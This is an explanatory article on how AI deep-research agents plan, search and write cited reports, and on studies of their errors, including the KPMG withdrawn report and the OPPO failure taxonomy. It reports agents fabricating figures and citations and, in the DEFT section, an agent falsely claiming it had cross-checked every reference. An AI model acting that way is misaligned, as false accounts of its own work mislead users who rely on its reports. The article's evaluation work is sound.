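# Accuracy and instruction-following failures in AI deep-research agents

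## How deep-research agents work and where they fail

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans an investigation, searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Within minutes, it produces something like a junior analyst's report, with headings, tables and links. This polish makes errors hard to see. Some reports contain figures that are false or that measure something other than what the report is discussing. Others leave out part of the planned investigation or answer a narrow question with a broad survey. When a user points out an error, the corrected version may contain new ones.

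Google launched the first product called Deep Research on 11 December 2024, inside its Gemini assistant (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with deep research in ChatGPT, and the AI search company Perplexity on 14 February. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, judged that all three did effectively the same thing, which was to collect information from many websites and use a model that could take in a lot of text to turn it into a report. By October 2026 the main consumer products were those three and the Research mode of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The underlying models have changed several times. ChatGPT's version now runs by default on OpenAI's latest models, according to the company's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. In April 2026 Google replaced the agent it offered software developers with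 two, a fast one and a more thorough one named Deep Research Max (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*). Test results from 2025 therefore usually apply to older systems than the ones that now have the same names.

*Research with ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes deep research from an ordinary chatbot's web search by the kind of question each suits. Search suits a single fact, such as the attendance at the last summer Olympics, and takes a few seconds. Deep research suits a question like what drives attendance at large sporting events, and may take 5 to 30 minutes because what the agent finds in one search determines what it looks for next. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java et al., 2025) defines the task by the breadth of the search rather than the length of the report. The agent has to explore and reason about many separate concepts before it can answer.

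More steps do not guarantee a better answer. In TWiT.tv's *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent asked four deep-research products one question about fitting a heat pump in a Sacramento home. Sargent ran ChatGPT's ordinary search as a control and checked the rebates and tax credits against official sources. The ordinary search took two and a half minutes and got every key fact right. ChatGPT's deep research took four minutes and got the tax credit wrong, according to TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026), an AI-generated summary that a person reviewed. One question is too few to rank the products.

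### From question to report

A city councillor might ask which three cities have cut bus fares most since 2022 and what happened to bus ridership in each. This question is invented, as are the cities and figures below.

The agent begins with a research plan, a list of sub-questions, steps or report sections. For the bus question, the plan might have four items: find cities that have cut fares since 2022, rank the cuts by percentage, compare bus ridership in the year before and the year after each of the three largest, and look for other causes, such as new routes. Ranking by percentage is already an interpretation, since "most" could also mean the largest sum of money, and the agent may not tell the user which reading it chose. (ChatGPT and Gemini let users edit the plan before the search starts.) In a system with several agents, the main model, or orchestrator, then gives the items to subagents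 as short written tasks, and a subagent doesn't see anything its task description leaves out. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account of Claude's Research feature, describes early versions in which subagents were told simply to research the semiconductor shortage. One explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

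The agent then turns each task into search queries. In the system that *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes, a task consists of a query and a note on what to look for in the pages it returns. The agent never sees pages that its queries miss. A search in English for cities that cut bus fares will favour places with press coverage in English, and may miss a larger cut described on a municipal website in Polish. In 2025, *Characterizing Deep Research* found that the agents it tested, including OpenAI's, covered only about half of the necessary queries. The ranking of results also matters. Anthropic's testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank high in search engines, over authoritative sources that ranked lower.

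A few searches return far more text than a report can use, so a model condenses the pages into summaries or short extracts. If a transit authority writes, "Boardings on buses and trams rose 18% in the first quarter of 2024 compared with the first quarter of 2023," a summary might keep only "ridership up 18%", omitting the types of transport and the period. Copying the exact wording doesn't fully prevent this, because an extract can still omit a heading or footnote needed to understand a number.

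Next, a model merges the summaries into research notes, usually with citations. It may combine two sources that disagree into one sentence that hides the disagreement, or cite only one page for a sentence that draws on three. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole process to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can change as they pass from agent to agent.

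The orchestrator reads the notes, orders more searches if it finds gaps, and assembles the report. If it has only the notes, it cannot restore details they left out. It can also lose its plan, because language models can hold only a limited number of tokens (fragments of text) at once. In Anthropic's 2025 system, earlier text dropped out past 200,000 tokens, so the orchestrator saved its plan to a separate memory at the start. Early findings in a long session can be lost the same way, and the agent in *DRBench* (2025), a test built around business research, has a component to guard against this.

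The last step is to produce the final text with its citations. In Anthropic's design, a separate agent reads the finished report and decides where citations belong. At this stage, a sentence that no page fully supports could be given a link to a page on roughly the right topic. The final text may also state a figure flatly when the agent's notes marked it as preliminary. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) said that the product often failed to convey uncertainty accurately at launch.

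Some systems separate these steps, while others combine them. AI-Q and MS-Agent, two leading open-source systems of 2026, divide the work among searchers, researchers and an orchestrator. OpenAI's agent of February 2025 ran on a model trained by reinforcement learning to plan, browse and backtrack by itself. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a million-token context window and a retrieval system that brings back earlier material. A larger window should reduce the need for compression, but details can still be lost when a system shortens an agent's history, as Hirsch and colleagues note, and even between one writing step and the next within a single agent.

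### Four ways to get the bus question wrong

Suppose the correct answer is that Kestwick halved its single fare in March 2023 and bus ridership rose 9% over the following year. Kestwick also opened several new routes in the month of the cut. Port Ellery cut its fare by 40% and its ridership rose 6%. Dunmarch cut its fare by 35% and its ridership stayed flat.

A misreported figure is one that the agent copied or calculated correctly but attached to the wrong entity, concept, period, unit or scope. For example, a report might say that bus ridership in Kestwick rose 18% in the year after the cut. The linked page does give 18%, but for buses and trams combined, over one quarter. This error is harder to catch than a copying slip, such as 81% for 18%, because a reader who searches the linked page for "18%" will find it and probably stop there.

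A report can also leave out parts of its plan. This one ranks the three cities correctly and gives ridership for Kestwick and Port Ellery. It omits ridership in Dunmarch and any discussion of other causes, though both were in the plan, and includes no note that they are missing. The councillor concludes that lower fares increase ridership, without learning that Dunmarch was the one city where they didn't, or that new routes may explain part of the rise in Kestwick.

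Agents also fail by giving generic answers, which cover the broad topic but omit the particulars. The councillor receives 3,000 words on the history of free public transport, passengers' sensitivity to price and the case for fairness to poorer riders, with half a dozen cities as illustrations and no ranking. The journalist Casey Newton got a mild version of this in early 2025 when he asked Google's and OpenAI's agents how publishers could benefit from the Fediverse, a network of connected social media services. In Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, he says Google's report of around 2,000 words made many of the same basic points as ChatGPT's 4,955-word report, but more abstractly and without the trade-offs that ChatGPT covered at length. The comparison was not quite even, because ChatGPT had first asked him four clarifying questions and so had more information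 about what he wanted.

The fourth failure occurs when the agent revises a finished report. The councillor writes back that the 18% includes trams. The agent agrees and produces a new version. Its table gives 9% for Kestwick, but the opening summary still gives 18%, and the correct ridership figure for Port Ellery is missing. Or the agent gives in too easily and replaces 18% with 12%, a number that appears in no source. Either version can be harder to check than the original because the user has reason to think the problem is solved.

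### Accuracy and instruction-following

Accuracy concerns whether the contents of a report are true and whether its sources support them. Instruction-following concerns whether the report is what the user asked for. In the examples above, the generic answer may be true and well sourced throughout and still be useless to the councillor. The report with the 18% follows its instructions, ranking three cities and giving a ridership figure for each, but one of the figures is wrong. Newton ran into the same problem when he asked OpenAI's agent to compare itself with Google's. It produced a comparison, but the comparison had Google's product coming out after OpenAI's, when it had come out nearly two months before.

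Accuracy covers both whether a claim is true and whether its cited source supports it. If a newspaper misprints Port Ellery's cut as 60% and the agent copies the figure, the source fully supports the claim, but the claim is false. An agent can also link a true claim to a page that does not mention it. Checking citations tests only support, so establishing whether a claim is true requires comparing it with independent evidence.

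The user asked for the three *largest* cuts, so the report can fail both standards because of something the agent did not find. If a fourth city, Varrow, abolished fares altogether in 2024 and no query turned it up, the ranking is wrong even if every number in the report is right and every link is good. A citation can support "largest" only if its source has already made the full comparison. The agents of 2025 left so much of the necessary searching undone that this kind of error is worth suspecting even when the footnotes check out.

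### Scoring a long report

Short answers are easy to mark against an answer key, as in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 multiple-choice and short-answer questions. OpenAI reported at the launch of deep research that the model behind it got 26.6% of the questions right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that tests with short, checkable answers do not carry over to long reports with many claims.

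In this field, a claim is one checkable statement taken from a report. The sentence "Kestwick halved its single fare in March 2023, and bus ridership rose 18% over the following year" contains at least four: how much the fare was cut, when it was cut, whether bus ridership rose or fell, and by how much over that year. A checker has to decide whether each claim needs a citation, which link belongs to it, and whether the linked page supports it. If a report makes 100 claims, and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the report has about a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of containing no errors. An average accuracy score also gives the same weight to a wrong date in a background paragraph as to a wrong figure in the headline finding.

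Checking a report's claims cannot catch omissions, because there is no sentence to check. To catch them, researchers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one question. A rubric for the bus question might require three named cities, a percentage cut for each, ridership before and after over periods of equal length, and a statement of whether the figures cover buses alone. Some criteria ("includes Kestwick") can only be written by someone who already knows the answer, which makes good rubrics slow and expensive to write. Rubrics also have to allow for two quite different reports both being good.

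*Characterizing Deep Research* scores the key claims that an agent uncovered separately from the prose around them. On its 100 tasks, the best system in 2025, OpenAI's, reached an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 would mean that it found everything required and added nothing wrong. This method measures the search but not how well the report serves its reader.

Whatever the method, a report's overall quality score is a poor guide to whether its citations support its claims. Hirsch and colleagues tested TrajectoryKit, an open-source system, in 2026 and found that its reports had a quality score competitive with MS-Agent's. But only 7.1% of TrajectoryKit's claims that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent.

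Most research teams don't have time to read hundreds of reports this way, so they give much of the work to an LLM judge, a language model that scores reports against a rubric or checks claims against sources. Anthropic used one to grade its research system on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. Its engineers tried using a separate judge for each criterion, but found that a single prompt asking for scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail grade agreed best with human graders. This worked especially well when the question had a clear answer. Human testers still caught problems that the automated tests missed, such as the system's preference for content farms.

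The judges also make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports with one of six verdicts, such as "hallucination" or "insufficient citations", and compared the results with the labels from their automated method, which runs on a small version of GPT-5. The two matched on 76% of the sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.62 between the method and the final human labels, and 0.71 between the human annotators before a third person settled their disagreements. Because there are six verdicts, a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the judge let a false sentence through. But a gap of two or three points between systems scored by a judge like this one is weak evidence that either is better.

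## Individual reports checked by expert readers

Someone who already knows a subject can check a report on it without a rubric or an LLM judge. Much of the early evidence about deep-research agents came from people who checked one or a few reports this way and traced the figures to their sources. These checks can show how an error arose, sometimes down to the web page it came from, and what its consequences were, but not how common it is, because people choose which reports to check and have more reason to write about the bad ones. Measuring how often errors occur requires an audit of many reports, chosen without regard to their quality.

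### Japan's smartphones

One of the first checks was of a sample report that OpenAI included on its launch page for deep research in February 2025. In the prompt, OpenAI asked for a table covering the ten largest developed and ten largest developing economies, with iOS and Android adoption rates, the share of people who want to learn another language, and the change in mobile penetration. It also asked which markets would suit a new iOS translation app.

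In *The Deep Research problem* (2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who knew the smartphone market well, checked one entry in a table from a deep-research report. The entry split Japan's smartphones into 69% iOS and 31% Android, citing Statcounter and Statista. Evans found problems with the question, the sources and the number.

The prompt asked for "adoption", which could mean unit sales, the installed base (the phones people currently own), share of use, or share of spending on apps. These measures have different values. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous prompt, but a careful analyst would have asked the client which measure they wanted, or at least stated which one the table showed.

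Statcounter and Statista were poor sources for any of these measures except perhaps share of use. Statcounter measures traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share because people use expensive phones more. Statista republishes other companies' data, and Evans thought citing it was like citing "a Google search result". Its figures for Japan came from the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, whose numbers moved by up to 20 percentage points from month to month. That is strange for a measure of phones that people already own, and Evans wasn't sure what Kantar was measuring.

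The 69% figure also didn't match the agent's own sources. Statcounter had not shown 69% for over a year, and Kantar had about 63% Android and 36% iOS, nearly the reverse of the table. Evans then found a Japanese regulator's survey of the installed base, which had about 53% Android and 47% iOS. The agent might have used an old Statcounter figure, mixed up Kantar's two columns, or made the number up, but the finished table doesn't show which.

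Correcting one of these problems would not have fixed the others. If the agent had copied Kantar's figure correctly, the table would have listed Japan at 36% iOS with an accurate citation, but that figure would still have been 11 points below the regulator's survey. Checking citations would have caught the wrong number but not the undefined term or the poor sources. The error also mattered for the task, because the user wanted markets for an iPhone app and the table showed a clear iPhone majority in a country where the regulator found Android slightly ahead.

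According to Evans, a deep-research agent has to work out what a person probably means by a vague question and also retrieve one exact figure. Language models do the first well and the second badly, while ordinary software is the reverse. In this table, the agent failed at the retrieval.

### Six questions with known answers

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, tested the same product in the same month. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) describes six questions whose answers its staff already knew.

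| Question | The agent's answer | FutureSearch's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reported score by an AI agent on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 17.5% | 34.5% |
| UK excess deaths per million, cumulative to the end of 2023 | 2,730 | 3,473 |
| Original source of a widely quoted projection of cybercrime costs | Statista | Cybersecurity Ventures |
| World market for alternative meat in 2023 | $7.2 billion | $6.4 billion |
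| Check Point Software's products and the cyberattacks each relates to | 34 products, with 118 of 170 table cells correct | 45 products |
| OpenAI's current research projects | Confirmed projects mixed with speculation, several announced ones missing | No single figure |

The Cybench score was out of date because the agent missed the result for o1, OpenAI's own model. FutureSearch attributes this to the agent preferring a figure that several sources repeated over the most recent one. This preference tends to favour old numbers, which have had longer to spread. The agent extrapolated the excess-deaths figure, which was about a fifth too low, from old data. It then looked for confirmation in places like Reddit instead of consulting the full dataset at Our World in Data, a statistics website.

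In two of the cases, the search found the right source, so better queries would not have prevented the error. The agent found the original Cybersecurity Ventures document but credited Statista. It also reported reading the Good Food Institute's market study, which contained the correct figure for alternative meat, but used a number from a worse source.

The Check Point table failed mainly by leaving out 11 products. It covered 34 products in 170 cells, and about 69% of those cells were right. If each product had five cells, as these figures suggest, a complete table would have had 225 cells, of which the agent got only 52% right. FutureSearch considered this kind of failure particularly dangerous because the table looked complete. Only a reader who already knew Check Point's product range would notice that products were missing.

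The six failures on six questions can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because FutureSearch chose the questions and the page is about strange failures. FutureSearch also judged the agent better than some competitors, though clearly worse than a capable person. Its *How Deep Research Agents Fail* adds examples from Google's and Perplexity's agents, and finds that some agents abandon an approach too early while others repeat a step that isn't working. To go beyond examples, the company built a test of 89 tasks with answers worked out by people, described in *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Jon Evans and colleagues, 2025). On that test, OpenAI's deep-research product did worse than o3, a later OpenAI model, did with ordinary web search.

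Single errors of this kind have continued in newer versions of these products, as with the tax credit in TWiT.tv's heat-pump test of 2026.

### KPMG's 45 citations

Errors do more harm when nobody catches them before publication. In October 2025 KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, published a report on customer experience and "agentic AI", AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, checked all 45 of its citations.

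GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 had a paraphrased title or an invented detail, such as a wrong author or date, but could be matched to a real page. The remaining 12 were too vague to match confidently. GPTZero then compared the 33 identifiable sources with the case studies that cited them. Its table lists 12 sources as supporting the case study, 7 as supporting part of it, and 14 as not supporting it.

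The accuracy of a citation's details was a poor guide to whether the source supported the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while eleven of the citations with faulty details led to pages that fully supported theirs. Correcting only the titles and authors would have left most of the false claims in place.

Several of the false claims drew on real sources that didn't support them. A source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN mentioned "agents", but they were human employees. The case study on Verbund, an Austrian electricity provider, was based on a press release about Qurrent, a Swedish start-up that Verbund's venture capital arm was funding. Claims that a Japanese railway was using AI agents to predict disruptions cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

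The organisations concerned confirmed much of this. Umesh (2026), in *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*, cites their statements to the *Financial Times*. The bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called its description "not accurate", and Transport for London called its own "misleading". Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, reports that the UK's National Health Service also disputed KPMG's description of it.

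Even a careful check can produce doubtful accusations. According to KPMG's report, 55% of chief executives rank AI as "their top investment priority". According to another KPMG publication from the same month, 71% call it "a top investment priority". City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* presents this as KPMG contradicting its own data, but the figures could both be right, since *the* top priority is different from *a* top priority. GPTZero itself acknowledged that there might be a plausible explanation.

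Nobody has shown that KPMG used a deep-research agent. GPTZero suspects that someone asked "an AI research tool" for examples of agentic AI and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. It bases this on the pattern of errors and on its own detector, which rated several case studies as likely AI-generated. KPMG's statement, printed in City AM, does not name a tool. The firm said it had removed the report, was reviewing how it came to be published, and expected staff to validate content and verify sources. The case shows how unchecked text of this kind can harm a firm and the people it describes, but it is not evidence against any particular product.

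By the time KPMG withdrew the report, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated its claims, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. An agent searching for examples of agentic AI could now find the same claims on several websites that appear independent. City AM notes that Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund in October 2025 for a report with AI errors. EY withdrew a study in May 2026. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* extends the list to PwC, the last of the Big Four. GPTZero finds these reports with an automated search for suspicious citations, so its findings don't show what share of consulting reports have the problem.

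### Twenty-one experts and three answer engines

A more systematic expert check predates deep research. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), a study from Salesforce AI Research and Pennsylvania State University, recruited people who had a PhD or were working on one and asked them to bring technical questions from their own fields. After a pilot with three people, 21 took part in the main study. Seven used You.com's chatbot, seven Bing Copilot and seven Perplexity. In 90-minute sessions, they put questions to their assigned system and to Google, and thought aloud as they read the results.

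These systems were answer engines, which retrieve pages for a query and have a language model write a cited summary of them, usually in one pass. They don't plan their research or choose new searches based on what they have read. The answers in the study drew on about three sources on average, so some of the complaints, such as answers being too short, may not apply to a deep-research agent that reads far more and writes thousands of words.

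All 21 participants complained that answers were too generic or lacked detail. One called an answer "very generic" and said it ignored the context of the question. Another wanted the system to ask questions before answering, as ChatGPT's deep research later did. All 21 also found citations that did not support the sentences they were attached to. One participant knew a statement was true but couldn't find it in the cited source. Eighteen noticed claims with no citation, and 16 objected to the confident tone.

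These figures count the people who raised a concern at least once during a session, not the number of faulty answers. Every participant found a bad citation, but this doesn't mean that most citations were bad. The study adds to the single cases by showing that experts in different fields, using three different products, ran into the same few problems.

It also recorded how people treat citations they don't check. One participant admitted to only noticing that a source was there: "I don't verify it." Many respondents to a more recent US survey of 1,503 people said they do check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). The survey relied on self-reports, though, and a quick comparison with another website would probably not have caught the error in Evans's table.

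### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Fourteen of the 21 participants in the Salesforce study said that verifying the answers made extra work. One pointed out that an answer with 300 sources would be no help, since each would need checking. Evans made the same argument about OpenAI's table, writing that it hadn't saved him any time if he had to check every number.

Evans also rejected the reply that the models will improve. If a table goes from 85% to 91% correct, he still can't trust it, because he doesn't know which entries are wrong. Only a system that was always right would change this. That standard seems too strict for a user who wants a rough idea of which markets to look at, and Evans says that these tools work best where errors don't matter or are easy to see. The standard is much harder to dismiss for a table going to a client. Checking a sample of the figures would take less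 work than checking them all, but would leave the unsampled ones in doubt.

Evans still thought the tool was useful. He estimated that an expert who needs a 20-page report on a familiar topic could use it to turn a couple of days' work into a couple of hours, and fix the mistakes along the way. The two views are compatible because the work of checking depends on what the reader already knows. An expert reading prose about a familiar field can judge many sentences without looking them up. But nobody knows the iPhone's share in 20 countries from memory, so checking such a table means finding the right source for each entry, which is most of the work of making it.

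The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), had good results with material he did not know well. *Is Deep Research deep?* describes how he used OpenAI's tool for a book arguing against pro-natalism, the view that falling birth rates call for efforts to raise them. A typical question was whether theorists of the demographic transition expected population to stabilise eventually, and the tool's answer was mostly yes. Quiggin asked for each reference's DOI or ISBN and located the work immediately. He then read the abstract, or a review if it was a book, to confirm that the summary was reasonably accurate. He found that this saved him a lot of time compared with Google Scholar, which could miss strands of the literature that his search terms didn't cover.

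Quiggin's check takes little effort because he needed to know what authors had argued, which an abstract usually states. The check could miss a misreported figure from the body of a paper or the omission of a school of thought. One reader, M Caswell, objected in the comments that Quiggin was the one doing the research, and that he was researching abstracts and reviews. Another, Alex SL, would also want to skim the methods, the results and the main figure. Quiggin had already conceded that many academics disapprove of citing from abstracts, but he saw no reason to doubt what authors said about their own conclusions.

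A check like his would probably have exposed a more recent invented finding. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise his own paper about using poetry workshops to discuss environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory, and did not contain that number, as Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. This was an ordinary chatbot summary rather than a deep-research report. Illingworth says that he caught the error only because the paper was his, and that a precise figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

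Illingworth's experience suggests that Evans's expert, who fixes all the mistakes in a couple of hours, needs to specialise in the report's exact subject. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (2026), a project on checking the claims in deep-research reports, annotators with PhD-level knowledge of one area of language-model research were often slower and less accurate when checking a report on a neighbouring area. Some claims could take hours each. A report that combines several fields, the kind people want an agent for, may have no single reader who can check all of it quickly.

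Reasoning is also harder to check than facts. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that a reader who did not do the work has to reconstruct the inferences behind a conclusion, and that skipping a step can hide errors that build on one another. Someone who writes the analysis themselves comes to understand those inferences while writing. On this view, someone who uses an agent saves time on writing but spends part of it understanding what the agent wrote.

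Whether checking is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed error would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures this trade-off in a small experiment where an AI model, not a person, reviewed drafts containing planted errors. The prompt assumed that each missed defect would add 600 minutes of later work. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts were defective, though the true share was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true share, it looked something up in every review. The false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later work. At these rates, skipping the checks would save time overall only if a missed defect added less than about 95 minutes of later work. The minutes are assumptions written into the prompt, so they don't measure how long a human check takes.

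There is little better evidence on that question. Evans estimated the couple of hours, and Quiggin gave an impression of time saved without timing the work both ways. People can be badly wrong about this. *Counting the Bandages* notes that software developers in a study by the evaluation group METR misjudged their own speedup from AI by about 40 percentage points.

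## A classification of failures in about 1,000 reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports from deep-research agents into 14 types. The paper introduces both the test that produced the reports, FINDER, and the classification, DEFT. A study like this shows what share of failures falls into each type, which checks of single reports can't show. The shares depend on the tasks the researchers set and on the labeler, which here was mostly a language model.

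### Stricter questions

FINDER's 100 tasks come from DeepResearch Bench, an earlier test by another group (not FutureSearch's similarly named Deep Research Bench). The OPPO team rewrote the questions, often making them much more demanding. One original question asks what role the "need for closure", a dislike of ambiguity, plays in people's acceptance of misinformation. FINDER's version asks for a research paper of at least 6,000 words with eight named sections, APA citations and at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. The FINDER test is unrelated to *FINDER* (2026), a later paper on how agents learn from experience.

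Each task has a checklist of about four items, for a total of 419. The items cover both content, such as defining the need for closure and explaining how psychologists measure it, and form, such as keeping to about 1,500 words. An LLM judge marks each item as passed or failed.

MiroFlow, an open-source framework running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the highest pass rate, at 72.2% of items with English prompts, but it passed only 54.8% with Chinese prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research passed 63.0%, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research 57.5% and Perplexity's agent 51.6%. At MiroFlow's English rate, a report with four items would pass all of them only about 27% of the time if the items were independent.

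A report could also pass its checklist despite poor sourcing. Only about 23% of the citations in MiroFlow's English reports supported the statements they were attached to, compared with 66% of those in o3's.

### From 1,568 codes to 14 types

The team built DEFT using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from their material instead of fixing them beforehand. A language model first wrote an analysis of what had gone wrong in each report. Five models from different developers, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4, then gave the failures short names and descriptions, known as codes. They started with three codes from earlier research, such as "failure to understand requirements", and added their own. The models differed greatly in how finely they divided the failures; for one batch of reports, DeepSeek proposed 477 codes and Grok proposed 29.

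The models proposed 1,568 codes across two batches. The team's software merged similar ones and dropped rare ones, leaving 51. Three human experts then helped group these into 14 types over three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 reports, compared their labels and revised the definitions in a discussion of about five hours. Finally, the team sorted the 14 types into three categories: reasoning, retrieval and generation. The team had held back two agents, WebThinker and OpenManus, and found that 36 of their reports required no new types.

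The team checked the judge using Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much coders agree beyond chance. It is calculated as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If coders disagree on 10% of labels and would disagree on 50% by chance, alpha is 0.8. Alpha between four human experts and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.82 for OpenManus's failures and 0.85 for WebThinker's. On checklist items, it was 0.80 for OpenManus and 0.87 for WebThinker.

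That is good agreement, but the paper gives alpha only for the three broad categories, so it doesn't show how reliably the judge can tell, for example, fabrication from a lack of rigour. The judge may also have had little evidence to work with. OPPO's published toolkit requires only the question and the finished report, so a model using it may have to infer from the text alone whether an agent searched too little or made something up.

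The paper's sample analysis shows how this can go wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed a report on plugins for the note-taking app Obsidian. It labeled two plugin closures dated July 2025 "entirely false future events" and classed Obsidian Bases, which the report described as an official plugin, as an invention. But July 2025 had passed when the paper came out in December, and Obsidian did introduce Bases that year. The model apparently treated events after its training as fabrications. The paper doesn't show how often this happened, but the example is a reason to treat the count of fabrications with caution.

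### What went wrong most often

| Category | Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.14%) | Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| | Misunderstood requirements | 10.55% |
| | Rigid planning | 5.60% |
| | Analysis too narrow | 0.90% |
| Retrieval (33.10%) | Too little information gathered | 16.30% |
| | No proper verification | 8.72% |
| | Sources badly integrated | 2.91% |
| | Reliability or relevance of information misrepresented | 2.91% |
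| | Poor use of information found | 2.26% |
| Generation (38.76%) | Fabricated content that looks professional | 18.95% |
| | Departure from the specification | 10.73% |
| | Lack of rigour, such as unstated uncertainty | 4.31% |
| | Repetitive padding | 2.51% |
| | Poor organisation | 2.26% |

These are shares of failures, not of reports. The figure for fabrication does not mean that 19% of reports contained invented material.

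The clearest example of a misreported figure is classified as poor use of information, one of the rarer types of failure. Gemini's agent was estimating the size of the Chinese market for the carbon strips through which metro trains draw current. It assumed that metro operators replace the strips about six times a year, a rate from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. The agent had also found and cited a 2023 paper about strip wear on a Guangzhou metro line, but did not use it for this estimate.

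The paper's example of fabrication is an essay on value investors written by Kimi K2, a Chinese model. According to the essay, the family fund of the investor Duan Yongping had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. The paper calls this figure "likely fabricated" because a private investor's detailed returns are not generally public. This is a reasonable suspicion, but weaker evidence than searching for the figure's source and finding none. A case of failed verification is easier to judge. The agent claimed to have cross-checked every reference in its report, but several links did not work and some references were review articles, which the user had asked it to exclude.

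Other reports left out much of the task. o3's agent was asked for a complete engineering design for a vibration-isolation system but covered only the hardware and the choice of sensors, which the study classifies as too narrow an analysis. MiroFlow claimed to cover more than 25 tablet models but gave specifications for 14, an example of badly integrated sources.

The classification puts generic answers under several types of failure. AFM, an open-source model, had to rank the ten leading research groups in quantum networking. It explained at length how to make such a ranking but named no groups, which counts as misunderstanding the requirements. A MiroFlow report was supposed to compare software plugins in a feature matrix, with benchmarks. It read more like a blog post and ended with five generic recommendations, so it counts as a departure from the specification. A report on power technologies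 counts as shallow because it named a standard business-analysis framework in a heading and never applied it.

DEFT has no type for poor recovery after a user's objection, because it classifies single reports and not revisions.

### Failures that occur together

The study also found three clusters of failure types that tended to appear together. Misunderstood requirements appeared with departures from the specification, badly integrated sources with poor organisation and padding, and gathering too little information with fabrication.

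The paper treats these links as causal, with poor retrieval leading to confident fabrication. Its correlations can't establish this, especially since the same judge assigned all the labels. A report with almost no sources is likely to look both under-researched and made up, whichever problem came first.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives better evidence from a later experiment, in which researchers deliberately broke the tools of four general-purpose agents over 2,100 runs. When a tool returned data that were cut short but looked complete, the agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent saw only half the rows of a table but reported $32,000 as the total revenue across all of them, when the true total was $48,750. Incomplete information seems to be more dangerous than none, since the agents honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of runs when file permissions blocked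 access.

These agents weren't writing research reports, but agents that do web research also often get incomplete information. For example, a search engine shows a short extract from a page even if the agent can't open the page.

### A score that hides small numbers of errors

DEFT converts the number of errors in each category, E, into a score. For 100 tasks, the score is S = 100 cos((E/100)(π/2)), which falls from 100 with no errors to 0 with 100 errors. Since E can't exceed the number of tasks, a report presumably counts at most once in each category, however many failures of that kind it contains.

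The curve starts almost flat and then steepens. For 15 errors, the angle is 0.15 × 90° = 13.5°, and its cosine gives a score of 97.2, whereas subtracting the errors from 100 would give 85. For 66 errors, the score is 50.9. The first 15 errors therefore lower the score by less than 3 points, while another 15 errors, from 66 to 81, lower it by 21.5.

The paper defends this shape as a way to avoid exaggerating differences between systems that are already reliable. But 15 faulty reports in 100 is a lot for someone who plans to rely on one of them. The error counts, worked out here by reversing the formula, are easier to interpret:

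| System (2025) | Reasoning errors | Retrieval errors | Generation errors | Checklist items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 29 | 15 | 29 | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 | 66.6% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 23 | 46 | 70 | 56.1% |
| o3 Deep Research | 47 | 74 | 71 | 57.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 66 | 59 | 80 | 51.6% |
| MiroFlow (English checklist) | 63 | 69 | 90 | 72.2% |

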